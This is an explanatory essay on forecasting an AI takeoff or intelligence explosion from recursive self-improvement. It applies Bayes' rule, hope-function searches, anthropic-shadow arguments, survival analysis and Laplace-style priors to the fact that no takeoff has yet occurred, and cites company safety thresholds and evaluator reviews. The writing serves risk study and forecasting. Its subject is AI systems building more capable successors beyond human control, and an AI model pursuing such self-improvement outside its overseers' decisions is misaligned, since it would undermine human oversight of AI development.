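# What the absence of an AI takeoff so far tells forecasters

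## Self-improving AI and the takeoff that has not come

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems help make better AI systems. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that this process could accelerate, with each better system producing the next one sooner, until machines far surpassed humans. AI systems have since passed many levels of ability, from beating the world's best Go players to finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a working day, and AI companies now use them heavily in their own research. No runaway rise has followed, and some people therefore doubt that one ever will. Others think its absence proves very little, because AI may not yet have reached the level at which a runaway rise would start.

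### Good's argument and the modern term

The mathematician and statistician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine would design machines better than people can, the machines it designed would be better designers still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

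Good's argument requires each machine to improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, and he did not show that it would. It also requires a machine that is good at design in particular. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* cites AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, to make Good's idea seem less far-fetched. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing itself millions of times, but it got better at Go and not at designing Go programs, so it did not produce the repeated self-improvement that Good described.

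Writers now use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in two senses. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of RSI, applies the term whether humans do almost all of the work or none of it, and whether the gains explode, speed progress up by some multiple, or fizzle out. RSI in this broad sense is at least ten years old, since the study's examples begin in 2016, when researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks. *When AI builds itself* (2026), published by the AI developer Anthropic, reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions what the "self" refers to and regards both RSI and the intelligence explosion as speculative.

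The broader sense of RSI suits this question better because it leaves open what happens after RSI occurs. Anthropic's narrower sense is close to what many researchers call full automation of AI R&D (research and development), the point at which AI can do all the research and engineering needed to build better AI.

### Acceleration, takeoff and superintelligence

People who argue about self-improving AI often run three different events together.

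Acceleration means that AI progress is faster, by some finite multiple, than it would be without AI's help. Suppose AI's help cuts the time a developer needs for each new generation of models from twelve months to six. If the following generations also take six months each, the developer is progressing twice as fast as before but is not continuing to speed up.

A takeoff, or "intelligence explosion", is a self-sustaining rise in AI capability in which each gain brings the next one sooner. Successive generations of AI might take twelve months to develop, then eight, then five. Each generation's gains would drive the progress that once depended on hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

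A runaway rise to superintelligence is a takeoff that continues until AI far surpasses human ability in every area. A takeoff could stop short of that, because progress might speed up for a while and then level off when it reaches some limit, such as the time it takes to train a model. AI could also reach superintelligence without a takeoff, through ordinary steady progress.

Published definitions blur these distinctions. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. A 2023 survey of machine learning researchers asked about a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. According to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53% of respondents thought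 this at least as likely as not. Both definitions specify a speed of progress, but neither requires it to keep rising. Progress that jumped to eleven times its old pace and stayed there would satisfy the survey's wording and still be an acceleration. Anyone who says that a takeoff has not happened therefore has to specify which event they mean.

By December 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and had attributed much of the acceleration to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But nobody had observed a takeoff or a runaway rise to superintelligence.

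### Levels and thresholds

A capability level is a stage on a stated scale of AI ability. One common scale ranks models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Anthropic reports that its best models completed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. The takeoff threshold is the unknown capability level, if there is one, at which takeoff begins.

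A takeoff may not have a discrete starting point. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an intelligence explosion as having one, but she also reports a rival view, which she attributes to the researcher Paul Christiano, that a slow ramp is more likely, with AI gradually becoming useful to AI research. There may also be no takeoff at any level of capability. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely but lists ways it could happen: returns to scale could diminish, chips and energy could run short, or more data and computing power might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

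How many levels of AI capability have been tested for takeoff depends on the scale used. Measured by the length of tasks they can complete, models have passed through many levels without a takeoff. Another scale is the share of a company's AI research that AI completes with only high-level supervision. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported a share of 26% in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. For a forecaster who expects takeoff only when the share nears 100%, most of the relevant levels are still untested.

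### What a non-event counts against

Bayes' rule is the standard way to update a probability in light of new evidence. The prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

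Good was a Bayesian. He did not believe in God, but Gizmodo recounts that he gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no evidence can move someone who starts from zero. Likewise, the absence of a takeoff so far cannot change the mind of someone who is certain that it will come or certain that it cannot.

Now take two hypotheses. According to one, a takeoff threshold exists, and it lies either at models that can complete day-long tasks or at models that can complete week-long tasks, with equal probability. According to the other, no level will ever set off a takeoff. The numbers are invented for the example. A forecaster gives the threshold hypothesis a prior of 20% and its rival 80%, which makes the odds 1 to 4. Models that can do day-long tasks then arrive, companies put them to work on AI research, and nothing takes off. If the threshold hypothesis is true, the probability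 of that silence was one half. If the rival is true, it was one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/2, and

posterior odds = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Odds of 1 to 8 are a probability of one in nine, or about 11%. The absence of a takeoff so far has nearly halved the forecaster's belief that a threshold exists.

If the forecaster had been certain that any threshold would be at day-long tasks, the absence of a takeoff would have ruled out the threshold hypothesis, and the posterior would be zero. If the forecaster had been certain that any threshold would be at week-long tasks, both hypotheses would have predicted no takeoff at day-long tasks, so the likelihood ratio would be one and the posterior would stay at 20%. The same observation leads to 11%, zero or 20% because a non-event counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis predicted the event.

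Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built "within the twentieth century" and would lead to an intelligence explosion, according to organism.earth's page of quotations from him. The century ended with neither. This counts against his date but hardly weakens his argument, which predicts an explosion only once such a machine exists.

An advocate of takeoff could abuse the rule by raising the threshold one level each time a level passes without a takeoff, and claiming each time that the theory had not yet predicted one. This violates Bayes' rule. The forecaster has to divide the probability among the levels before looking, and the takeoff hypothesis loses whatever probability was assigned to a level that passes without a takeoff. In the example, half of the original 20% was assigned to day-long tasks, and reinterpreting the theory later cannot restore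 it. The abuse is harder to catch when nobody wrote the probabilities down beforehand, as is usual with AI forecasts.

### Forecasts and warning signs

Forecasts from late 2026 show how much timelines depend on views about recursive self-improvement (RSI). In September, Naam (2026) made the sceptic's case on RSI in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. In early November, Cotra (2026) argued from METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) recounted in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by mid-November many people were reconsidering their timelines in response to METR.

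Cotra's claim depends heavily on its "if". An acceleration supports takeoff only to the extent that the takeoff hypothesis predicted it more strongly than rival hypotheses did, and the same rule applies to events that have not happened. Some rival hypotheses also predicted an acceleration. In one of the futures that Anthropic sketches, AI does most of the development work while people still choose directions and judge results, and the steps that have not sped up limit the overall pace. That future would also include a marked acceleration around now. Forecasters therefore need to weigh both the acceleration so far and the absence of a takeoff.

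Policies are exposed to the same problem, because several of them require action when a warning sign appears. Anthropic's safety policy contains a policy threshold, meaning a level of capability or acceleration written into a company's rules, which is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. No takeoff had occurred. A policy threshold marks the point at which a company has decided to be worried, and the takeoff threshold, if one exists, could be higher or lower.

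Waiting for signs makes sense only if they come early enough and the right people can see them, and neither is assured. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. GovAI wants governments to place auditors inside the leading companies and to require reports on how far AI has automated their research. These proposals are most useful if a threshold may be close, but governments can wait for clearer signs if the lack of a takeoff so far has made a threshold improbable.

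### The question stated exactly

Number the capability levels on some chosen scale 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let T be the level at which takeoff begins, and let T be infinite if no level sets one off. Silence at levels 1 to k means that AI systems reached each of those levels, developers used them for AI research, and no takeoff followed. The question is how probable it then is that a takeoff threshold lies at some later level. If silence shows that T is greater than k, the answer is

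P(T < ∞ | T > k) = P(k < T < ∞) / P(T > k).

The numerator on the right-hand side is the prior probability that the forecaster placed on the levels still to come. The denominator is that probability plus the prior probability that there is no threshold. In the worked example, the numerator is 10% and the denominator is 90%, which again gives one in nine.

In this example, the probability that a threshold exists at any level fell from 20% to 11%, while the probability that it lies at week-long tasks rose from 10% to 11%. A forecaster who says that the absence of a takeoff so far "lowers the risk" therefore has to specify whether that means the risk over all levels, as it looked at the start, or the risk that remains.

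The formula also assumes that a takeoff would be visible once it began, which is doubtful for the newest levels. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a single cycle of many feedback loops in AI research could take months or years, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that developers could cross the threshold without realising it. A few weeks without a visible takeoff after a new model appears are therefore much weaker evidence than several years without one, and forecasters have to leave some probability on a takeoff that has started but is not yet visible.

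## How a run of non-events changes belief in an unknown threshold

A forecaster who suspects that some level of AI capability would set off a takeoff, but does not know which level, is in much the same position as someone searching a desk for a letter that may not be there. Each empty drawer makes it less likely that the desk holds the letter, but also leaves fewer places where the letter could be. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out how these two effects combine, and their result applies equally to takeoff thresholds.

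### The desk with eight drawers

In their problem, an assistant puts letters in the desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the other 20%. The desk has eight drawers, and a letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of them. The searcher opens one drawer after another and finds nothing. How probable is it now that the letter is in the desk, and how probable is it that the letter is in the next drawer?

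To ask the same about takeoff, let p be the prior probability that a threshold lies at one of n levels, all equally likely, and suppose that the first k levels pass in silence. If a threshold exists, the probability of that silence is (n − k)/n, the fraction of levels still untested. If there is no threshold, the probability is one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a threshold lies ahead is

[p(n − k)/n] / [p(n − k)/n + (1 − p)] = p(n − k)/(n − pk).

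The n − k untested levels share this probability equally. Dividing by n − k gives the hazard, which is the probability that takeoff begins at the next level given that it has not begun yet:

hazard = p/(n − pk).

With p = 0.8 and n = 8, belief in a threshold starts at 0.80 and the hazard at 0.10. After four levels without an event, belief has fallen to 0.67 and the hazard has risen to 0.17. After seven, both are 0.33, because only one level remains.

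The hazard rises even though the next level still has the 10 percentage points of probability it started with. Four levels have passed without a takeoff, which removes 40 points of other possibilities and leaves 60, and 10 out of 60 is 0.17. So a sceptic who has become less convinced that takeoff will ever happen and an engineer who is more nervous about the next model than about the last one can both be reasoning correctly. A company deciding whether to train its next model needs the hazard, while a government deciding whether takeoff is worth preparing for at all needs the probability that it ever happens.

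Falk and colleagues also discuss a version from a Graham Greene novel. A host invites six guests to pull crackers from a barrel, and one cracker may contain a bomb. If the chance that the bomb exists is one half, the first guest faces a risk of 1/12, and the sixth, if everyone before has survived, a risk of 1/7. Before anyone pulls, though, every place in the queue carries the same risk of 1/12, because later guests face the higher risk only if the earlier ones were unharmed. So the guest who pushes to the front, thinking the odds will never be as good again, gains nothing. Similarly, a rising hazard is not evidence that the later capability levels were more dangerous all along.

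The rise in the hazard also depends on each silent level being ruled out for good. Falk and colleagues describe a drunk man who tries keys in the dark and forgets which ones he has tried. His hope of having the right bunch falls more slowly than in an ordinary search, and his hope for the next key falls instead of rising. If the desk's searcher were as forgetful, four fruitless attempts would leave belief at 0.70 and the hazard at about 0.09. A fixed threshold resembles the ordinary search. If takeoff instead depends on a lucky discovery that any capable model might make, each new model is more like another of the drunk man's attempts, and silence lowers both belief and the hazard. A delay before a takeoff becomes visible also makes it less certain that a silent level has been ruled out.

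Anyone who starts at 80% can foresee most of the decline. At the first level there is a 90% chance of no takeoff, which would lower belief to 78%, and a 10% chance of a takeoff, which would raise it to 100%. The weighted average is still 80%, so there is no reason to lower the estimate in advance. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains that a good Bayesian may expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction, but only within limits. For example, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. One reader of the essay pointed out that beliefs can also move away from the truth. Someone travelling down a river that may have a waterfall becomes less convinced of it with every mile that passes without one, even if the waterfall is at the very end.

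### What people get wrong

Falk and colleagues gave the desk problem, and an equivalent one about waiting for a late bus, to 61 students in Massachusetts. Each student answered both problems, giving numbers for one and saying only whether each probability went up or down for the other. One problem asked about the overall probability, and the other asked about the next drawer or the next five minutes. Thirty-five students saw that the overall probability falls and 27 saw that the short-term probability rises, but only 12 got both directions right, and nobody got a full set of numbers correct.

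About two thirds of the answers held one of the two quantities constant. Some students insisted that the desk had an 80% chance of containing the letter however many drawers they had opened. Others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted ten points for every empty one, which gives 40% after four drawers instead of the correct 67%. Falk and colleagues suggest that the students treated the probability as a property of the desk rather than a description of what the searcher knows. They also suspect that statistics courses had emphasised the independence of coin tosses so much that students assumed it applied to drawers. The drawers are not independent, because finding one empty makes the letter more likely to be in each unopened drawer.

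Both mistakes are easy to make about AI. An advocate of takeoff who is as confident after four levels without one as before has held the 80% constant. A sceptic who deducts a fixed amount for each new model that fails to take off has held the 10% constant, and will lower their estimate too quickly.

Students did much better when Falk and colleagues redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, and told them that the letter was certainly in one of the ten. The arithmetic is identical, but now the students could see where the missing 20% was. A third of the answers in one survey were right, and 56% in a larger one in Jerusalem. But no student in either survey then solved the bus problem, even right after solving the desk problem. For takeoff, the locked drawers stand for the possibility that no level sets one off. After four levels pass without a takeoff, four unlocked drawers and two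 locked ones remain, so the probability that some level will set one off is four out of six, or 0.67.

### The shape of the prior

Equal probability at every level is convenient, but few people believe it. The calculation works for any prior. Let F be the probability, assuming that a threshold exists, that it would have been at one of the levels already passed. The probability that a threshold lies ahead is then

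p(1 − F)/(1 − pF).

If the threshold is equally likely to be at each level, F is k/n. The table compares that case with two lopsided priors. All three start from an 80% belief that there is a threshold somewhere among eight levels. The late prior puts 1 percentage point on each of the first six levels and 37 on each of the last two. The early prior puts 37 on each of the first two and 1 on each of the rest. Each cell gives the belief that a threshold lies ahead, followed by the hazard at the next level.

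| Prior | Before any level | After four silent levels | After six silent levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.67, 0.17 | 0.50, 0.25 |
| Late | 0.80, 0.01 | 0.79, 0.01 | 0.79, 0.39 |
| Early | 0.80, 0.37 | 0.17, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.05 |

After four silent levels, the early forecaster's belief is almost gone, while the late forecaster's has barely changed. After six, the late forecaster is still at 79% and thinks there is a 39% chance that the next level sets off a takeoff. This position is legitimate if the forecaster held the late prior from the start, but it commits them to lowering their belief to 65% if the seventh level is silent and to zero if the eighth is too.

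People who think that AI must automate most of the research before anything dramatic happens often have late priors. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that AI research might start speeding up substantially once models can complete month-long tasks. On that view, the absence of a takeoff at hour-long tasks is very weak evidence. The paper also roughly halves its probability of full automation of AI R&D within three years, in response to the evidence of 2025. But that update concerns how soon AI will reach each capability level, and has no direct bearing on which level, if any, is the threshold.

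Computing power gives a more realistic example, because the amount needed to reach a threshold is uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% probability to a threshold between 10^24 and 10^34 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in training a model), spread evenly across the ten orders of magnitude. Developers then train models with up to 10^27 FLOP, and no takeoff follows. Three of the ten orders of magnitude have passed, so F is 0.3 and belief in the threshold falls to 74%.

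Now suppose the forecaster spreads the same 80% evenly over the raw number of operations. Nine tenths of the probability then lies between 10^33 and 10^34. Training runs of 10^27 FLOP have tested only one ten-millionth of the range, so belief stays at 80% to several decimal places. Spreading the probability over orders of magnitude makes more sense when nobody knows even the rough size of the threshold. It also fits the fact that developers have generally had to multiply computing power to get each further gain in capability. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from a research group that studies AI trends, makes a similar adjustment for what has not yet happened. It starts from a distribution over the computing power needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and corrects it for the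 fact that no such AI had appeared at about 10^25 FLOP, the size of the largest training run at the time.

The bottom of the range also matters, because a level adds to F only if somebody seriously thought that AI at that level might set off a takeoff. A sceptic could start the count with the chess programs of the 1990s and point to a very long list of levels that passed without a takeoff, but those levels add no information if nobody thought that a chess program might set one off.

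### Counting levels

The choice of scale can change the answer even when everyone agrees on the facts. Anthropic's best models have gone from four-minute tasks to twelve-hour ones, which is about seven and a half doublings. A forecaster might start with an 80% belief in a threshold somewhere between four-minute tasks and tasks that fill a working year of 2,000 hours, with equal probability on each doubling. About half of the fifteen or so doublings in that range have passed without a takeoff, so belief falls to 67%. Another forecaster might spread the 80% evenly over the share of a company's AI research that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Anthropic's share is 26%, which lowers this forecaster's belief only to 75%. The two scales reflect different assumptions about where the danger lies, and forecasters should debate those assumptions before they debate the length of the record.

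Dividing a given scale more finely should not change the result. If we split each of the eight levels into ten, the four silent levels become forty out of eighty. The formula still gives 0.67, because each smaller level has only a tenth of the original level's probability.

If a forecaster treats the levels as independent trials, the result can depend on how finely the levels are divided. Suppose the forecaster thinks with 80% probability that takeoff is possible, and that if it is, each level has a separate 10% chance of triggering it. Four levels without a takeoff lower the probability that takeoff is possible to 72%. If the forecaster then splits each level into tenths but keeps the 10% chance for each tenth, the same record counts as forty failures, and the probability falls to 6% without any new evidence.

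Results at closely spaced capability levels are far from independent. A model that can complete ten-hour tasks differs little from one that can complete nine-hour tasks. Developers probably trained both with similar methods and used them in the same laboratories, with the same shortage of chips. If experiments that took weeks to run prevented the nine-hour model from setting off a takeoff, they will probably prevent the ten-hour model from doing so too. The absence of a takeoff at the second level was almost certain given its absence at the first, so it adds hardly any evidence.

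The researcher Tom Davidson's well-known method of forecasting AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual work) has the same difficulty. It treats the failure to build AGI so far as a string of failed trials, using a generalisation of Laplace's rule of succession. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* describes three possible definitions of a trial: a calendar year, a 1% increase in computing power and a 1% increase in the total years of work by researchers. A year in which computing power grows tenfold is one trial by the first definition and about 231 by the second. Davidson's framework can handle this because the user also chooses the probability of success on the first trial, and can set it lower for smaller trials. Changing the definition without adjusting that probability gives a spurious result.

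A LessWrong commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative Priors Over AI Timelines* rejected the whole approach. The commenter argued that if the chance of success per trial is known and fixed, every failure leaves the world in exactly the same state, which is "obvious nonsense" for a technology that builds on earlier work. Another commenter replied that many respectable models of innovation have the same feature and treat each paper or patent as a lottery ticket. The lottery comparison fits a capability threshold badly, because each new AI model brings the field closer to the threshold if there is one, though it may suit a search for one lucky idea.

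### When belief in takeoff should begin to fall

In the LessWrong post *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), the writer expected their probability of a takeoff within the next ten years to keep rising as technology advanced. They asked whether they should start to lower it at some point if no takeoff came.

One reply applied the model of Falk and colleagues to the arrival of AI, starting in 2000 with a 90% belief that it would come eventually, and tried several priors for the date. The table shows three of them: an even spread over the century, a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, and an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 years, which makes the yearly risk constant if AI is coming at all. The last column shows when the estimate for the next ten years peaks, which was the original question.

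| Prior for the date | Belief in 2030 | Belief in 2050 | Belief in 2070 | Peak of the ten-year estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 2000 to 2100 | 86% | 82% | 73% | 47%, in 2090 |
| Bell curve around 2050 | 90% | 82% | 17% | 58%, in the mid-2050s |
| Exponential, mean 50 years | 83% | 77% | 69% | 16%, in 2000 |

Under all three priors, the belief that AI will ever arrive starts falling in the first year without it, though at first it may fall too slowly to notice. The estimate for the next ten years can keep rising for half a century or more or start falling at once, depending on the prior. So in expecting a long rise, the questioner was already assuming something about the prior's shape. The reply also used these figures to defend people whose early predictions about AI had failed. Unless they had been highly confident that AI would come early, its absence should have weakened their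 belief only a little.

Dates are a poor scale for takeoff, however, because a decade in which AI hardly improves tests very few levels. Another commenter in the thread separated the arrival of roughly human-level AI from the takeoff that might follow. Years without human-level AI would be weak evidence about takeoff, but if human-level AI arrived and no takeoff followed soon after, belief in takeoff should fall sharply. Belief should therefore fall sharply when AI passes the levels where the forecaster's F had placed most of the probability, whatever the year.

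### If nobody is left to notice

The same commenter raised the possibility that a takeoff tends to wipe out the species that causes it. If so, only people who have not had a takeoff can look back over the record, and perhaps they should learn nothing from the absence of one.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) developed this argument for natural disasters in *Anthropic Shadow*. Suppose the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in a given million years is one half, and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving it. The probability of an eruption that humanity survives is 0.05, and the probability of no eruption is 0.50. Among the histories that humanity survives, only 0.05/0.55, or one in eleven, contain an eruption. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would put it 5.5 times too low. The deadlier the event, the larger the error, and for events that would certainly kill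 everyone, Ćirković and colleagues recommend "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They list AI among the threats to human survival but concentrate on natural hazards, because deep history contains little information about most man-made ones.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. He imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could still record an eruption that killed every human, so she can treat a quiet past as ordinary evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history and geology. The only relevant thing he knows that Jill does not is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect his view of volcanoes.

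Thomas also explains that the factor of 5.5 comes from assuming the true chance is one half and working out how many eruptions survivors would find in their past. Someone studying the record instead knows how many eruptions there were and wants to infer the chance. Humanity's survival is itself evidence that the chance is low, which Ćirković and colleagues leave out. Once it is included, the two effects cancel, and over a long record the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

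Two studies of diet illustrate his point. A researcher who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing from finding that none of them has died of a heart attack. If the researcher had picked the same people at random when they were young, their all living to 100 would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks humanity's past is more like the second study. His argument assumes that people should match their confidence to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist, which he concedes is controversial. *A Pin and a Balloon*, an earlier paper on runaway global warming, defends the anthropic shadow against several other objections. Still, Thomas has the stronger case, because his opponents have to explain why Jack and Jill should disagree about volcanoes when they have the same geological evidence.

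For takeoff, this disagreement makes only a modest difference to the forecast. Consider the earlier example with eight levels, an 80% prior and four silent levels. If Thomas is right, the ordinary calculation stands, with belief in a threshold at 67% and a hazard of 17%. If Ćirković and colleagues are right, and every takeoff would kill everyone before anyone could record it, silence is no evidence against a threshold. Belief then stays at 80%, spread over four levels instead of eight, and the hazard is 20%.

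But a takeoff is a rise in AI capability, which people could survive or at least live long enough to notice. The objection applies only to takeoffs that are both fatal and too fast for anyone to notice. If one takeoff in ten were like that, belief after four silent levels would be 68% on the view of Ćirković and colleagues, only one percentage point higher than on Thomas's.

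## Survival models: telling "not yet" from "never"

Medical studies usually end before every patient's outcome is known. A patient whose cancer has not come back after three years may relapse in the fourth year or never. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such incomplete data. The data on AI takeoff are incomplete in the same way, since a takeoff may happen later or never.

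### Patients who have not relapsed

Suppose surgeons remove a tumour from each of ten patients, and doctors check them once a year. Two patients relapse in the first year and two more in the second. Two others then move abroad, and the doctors lose touch with them. One of the remaining four relapses in the third year, and the study ends with three patients still well.

The hazard in each year is the share of patients under observation who relapse in that year, which is 2/10, then 2/8, then 1/4. The survival function S(t) is the probability of getting through the first t years without a relapse. Multiplying the yearly chances of staying well gives

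S(3) = (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45.

Statisticians call the two patients who moved away and the three who were still well at the end right-censored, because the doctors know only that they had not relapsed by their last check. Assuming that the two who moved stayed well would put three-year survival at 5/10, or 50%. Leaving them out would put it at 3/8, or 37.5%. The correct calculation includes them only for the two years in which doctors could observe them.

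The likelihood of a set of hazards is the probability of the doctors' records given those hazards. A patient who relapses in year t contributes S(t − 1) × h(t), the probability of staying well until then and relapsing in that year. A patient last seen well at the end of year c contributes only S(c). The ten patients had five relapses in 22 patient-years of observation, so if the hazard is the same h every year, the likelihood is h^5 × (1 − h)^17. It is highest at h = 5/22, or about 23% a year.

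We have only one history, and it contains no takeoff, so the likelihood of a constant hazard h after n periods is (1 − h)^n. This is highest at h = 0 for any n, so "never" always fits best. Small hazards fit almost as well, though, so the good fit proves little. We learn more by calculating which hazards would have made the absence of a takeoff surprising. Researchers have used AI to improve AI for about ten years. If the yearly hazard of takeoff had been 26% throughout, the probability of seeing none in ten years would have been 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore excludes constant hazards above 26% a year, but no lower ones.

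These calculations assume that observation stops for reasons unrelated to the event. If patients stop coming to the clinic because they feel ill, those who remain are healthier than the whole group. The AI record stops at the present day because nobody can observe the future, which causes no bias. But if developers shelved or concealed the models that looked closest to takeoff, the visible record would understate the risk.

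### What the clock should measure

Survival models need a clock on which equal intervals carry roughly equal risk, or at least a risk that changes in a known way. A tyre wears out with distance, for example, so ten years without a puncture is weak evidence that the tyre is durable if the car stayed in a garage. For AI, the clock could measure years, researchers' work, computing power or capability.

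The choice of clock affects both how strongly the lack of a takeoff so far counts as evidence and how much risk a forecaster sees ahead. The length of the tasks that Anthropic's best models can complete doubled about seven and a half times in the two years to March 2026. Suppose two forecasters each think it 50% likely that takeoff is possible. If it is possible, the first puts the hazard at 5% per year and the second at 5% per doubling, so the first gives two years without a takeoff a probability of 0.90 and the second gives them 0.68. By Bayes' rule, the first lowers the probability that takeoff is possible to 47% and the second lowers it to 41%. But the second also sees more risk ahead. If takeoff is possible and task lengths keep growing at the same pace, the second puts the chance of takeoff over the next two years at 32%, compared with 10% for the first.

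A takeoff threshold is a capability level, so capability is the natural main clock. But time matters too, because developers need time at each level to turn a better model into further improvements. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold, and the median time until the takeoff becomes visible is one year, with the same hazard every month. The probability of seeing no takeoff would then be 0.84 after three months and 0.125 after three years. A forecaster who began with a 50% belief that this level was the threshold would, after seeing no takeoff, be at 46% after three months and 11% after three years. Forecasters therefore need to record how long developers worked at each level as well as which levels AI reached.

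### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), written for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, sets out in full his method of forecasting AGI from a string of failed trials. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and has learned each year only how much time, work and computing power had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then asks what that person should believe about when AGI will arrive. The report does not forecast takeoff, but it is a detailed example of how to reason from a long run of failures.

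He starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, for an observer who has seen it rise on each of N days and knows nothing else about the universe. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value of this chance from zero to one was initially equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) for the next sunrise. This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if the observer adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

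For AGI, the trials are years and they have all failed. After the 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year. The probability of failing in all of the following sixteen years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 0.80,

so the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 is 20%.

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given implausibly high probabilities in 1956. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial and an n/(n + 1) chance within the first n trials. With one-year trials, the founders of AI research should therefore have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Sixty-four failures lower the estimate a lot, but it is still too high because nobody had reason to accept the initial probability. The ten-year probability also depends on the length of a trial, rising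 from 83% with two-year trials to 99% with one-month trials.

The rule is also the basis for the common guess that something will continue for about as long as it already has. Davidson gives the example of a building that was built a month ago. Few people would expect it to come down within another month, because they know how long buildings usually stand.

### Replacing ignorance with a weak prior

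Davidson's method keeps Laplace's repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. Two of them fix the prior. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, and the number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures

probability of success on the next trial = 1/(N + n/v).

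Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2 and v is 1.

To choose the first-trial probability, he looked at how often comparable things happen. He listed eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Since the list leaves out fields that failed, he took a cautious estimate of 1/300 for a year of work and an optimistic one of 1/50. Mathematicians settle a notable open conjecture with a probability of about 1/170 a year. Technologies that transform work and society are so rare that he thought the figure for AGI should be below 1/130. He also checked what would follow if he treated every ambitious technology under development in 2020 in the same way, and concluded that figures above 1/100 would predict too many breakthroughs. He settled on 1/300, with a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and called all these arguments fairly weak. (Epoch AI's explainer,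 *Grokking Semi-informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, gives the first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the resulting chance of AGI by 2036.)

The number of virtual successes matters most to someone who started out optimistic. After 100 failures, a forecaster who starts at 1/100 falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/110 with ten, and to 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Ten would suit a forecaster who had seen many similar projects and knew quite precisely how hard AGI was, while a tenth would suit one who knew that AGI was either very easy or very hard. Davidson thought neither description fitted and preferred values between one half and one.

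The third input is the start time, which he mostly set at 1956. A forecaster learns almost nothing from failures before the start time. An earlier start lowers the forecast, but early years should count for less than years of modern research. People have arguably tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, starting then and counting every year equally would cut the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.22%. Weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress reduces the whole period before 1956 to between 139 and 220 modern years, which gives a forecast between 4% and 5%.

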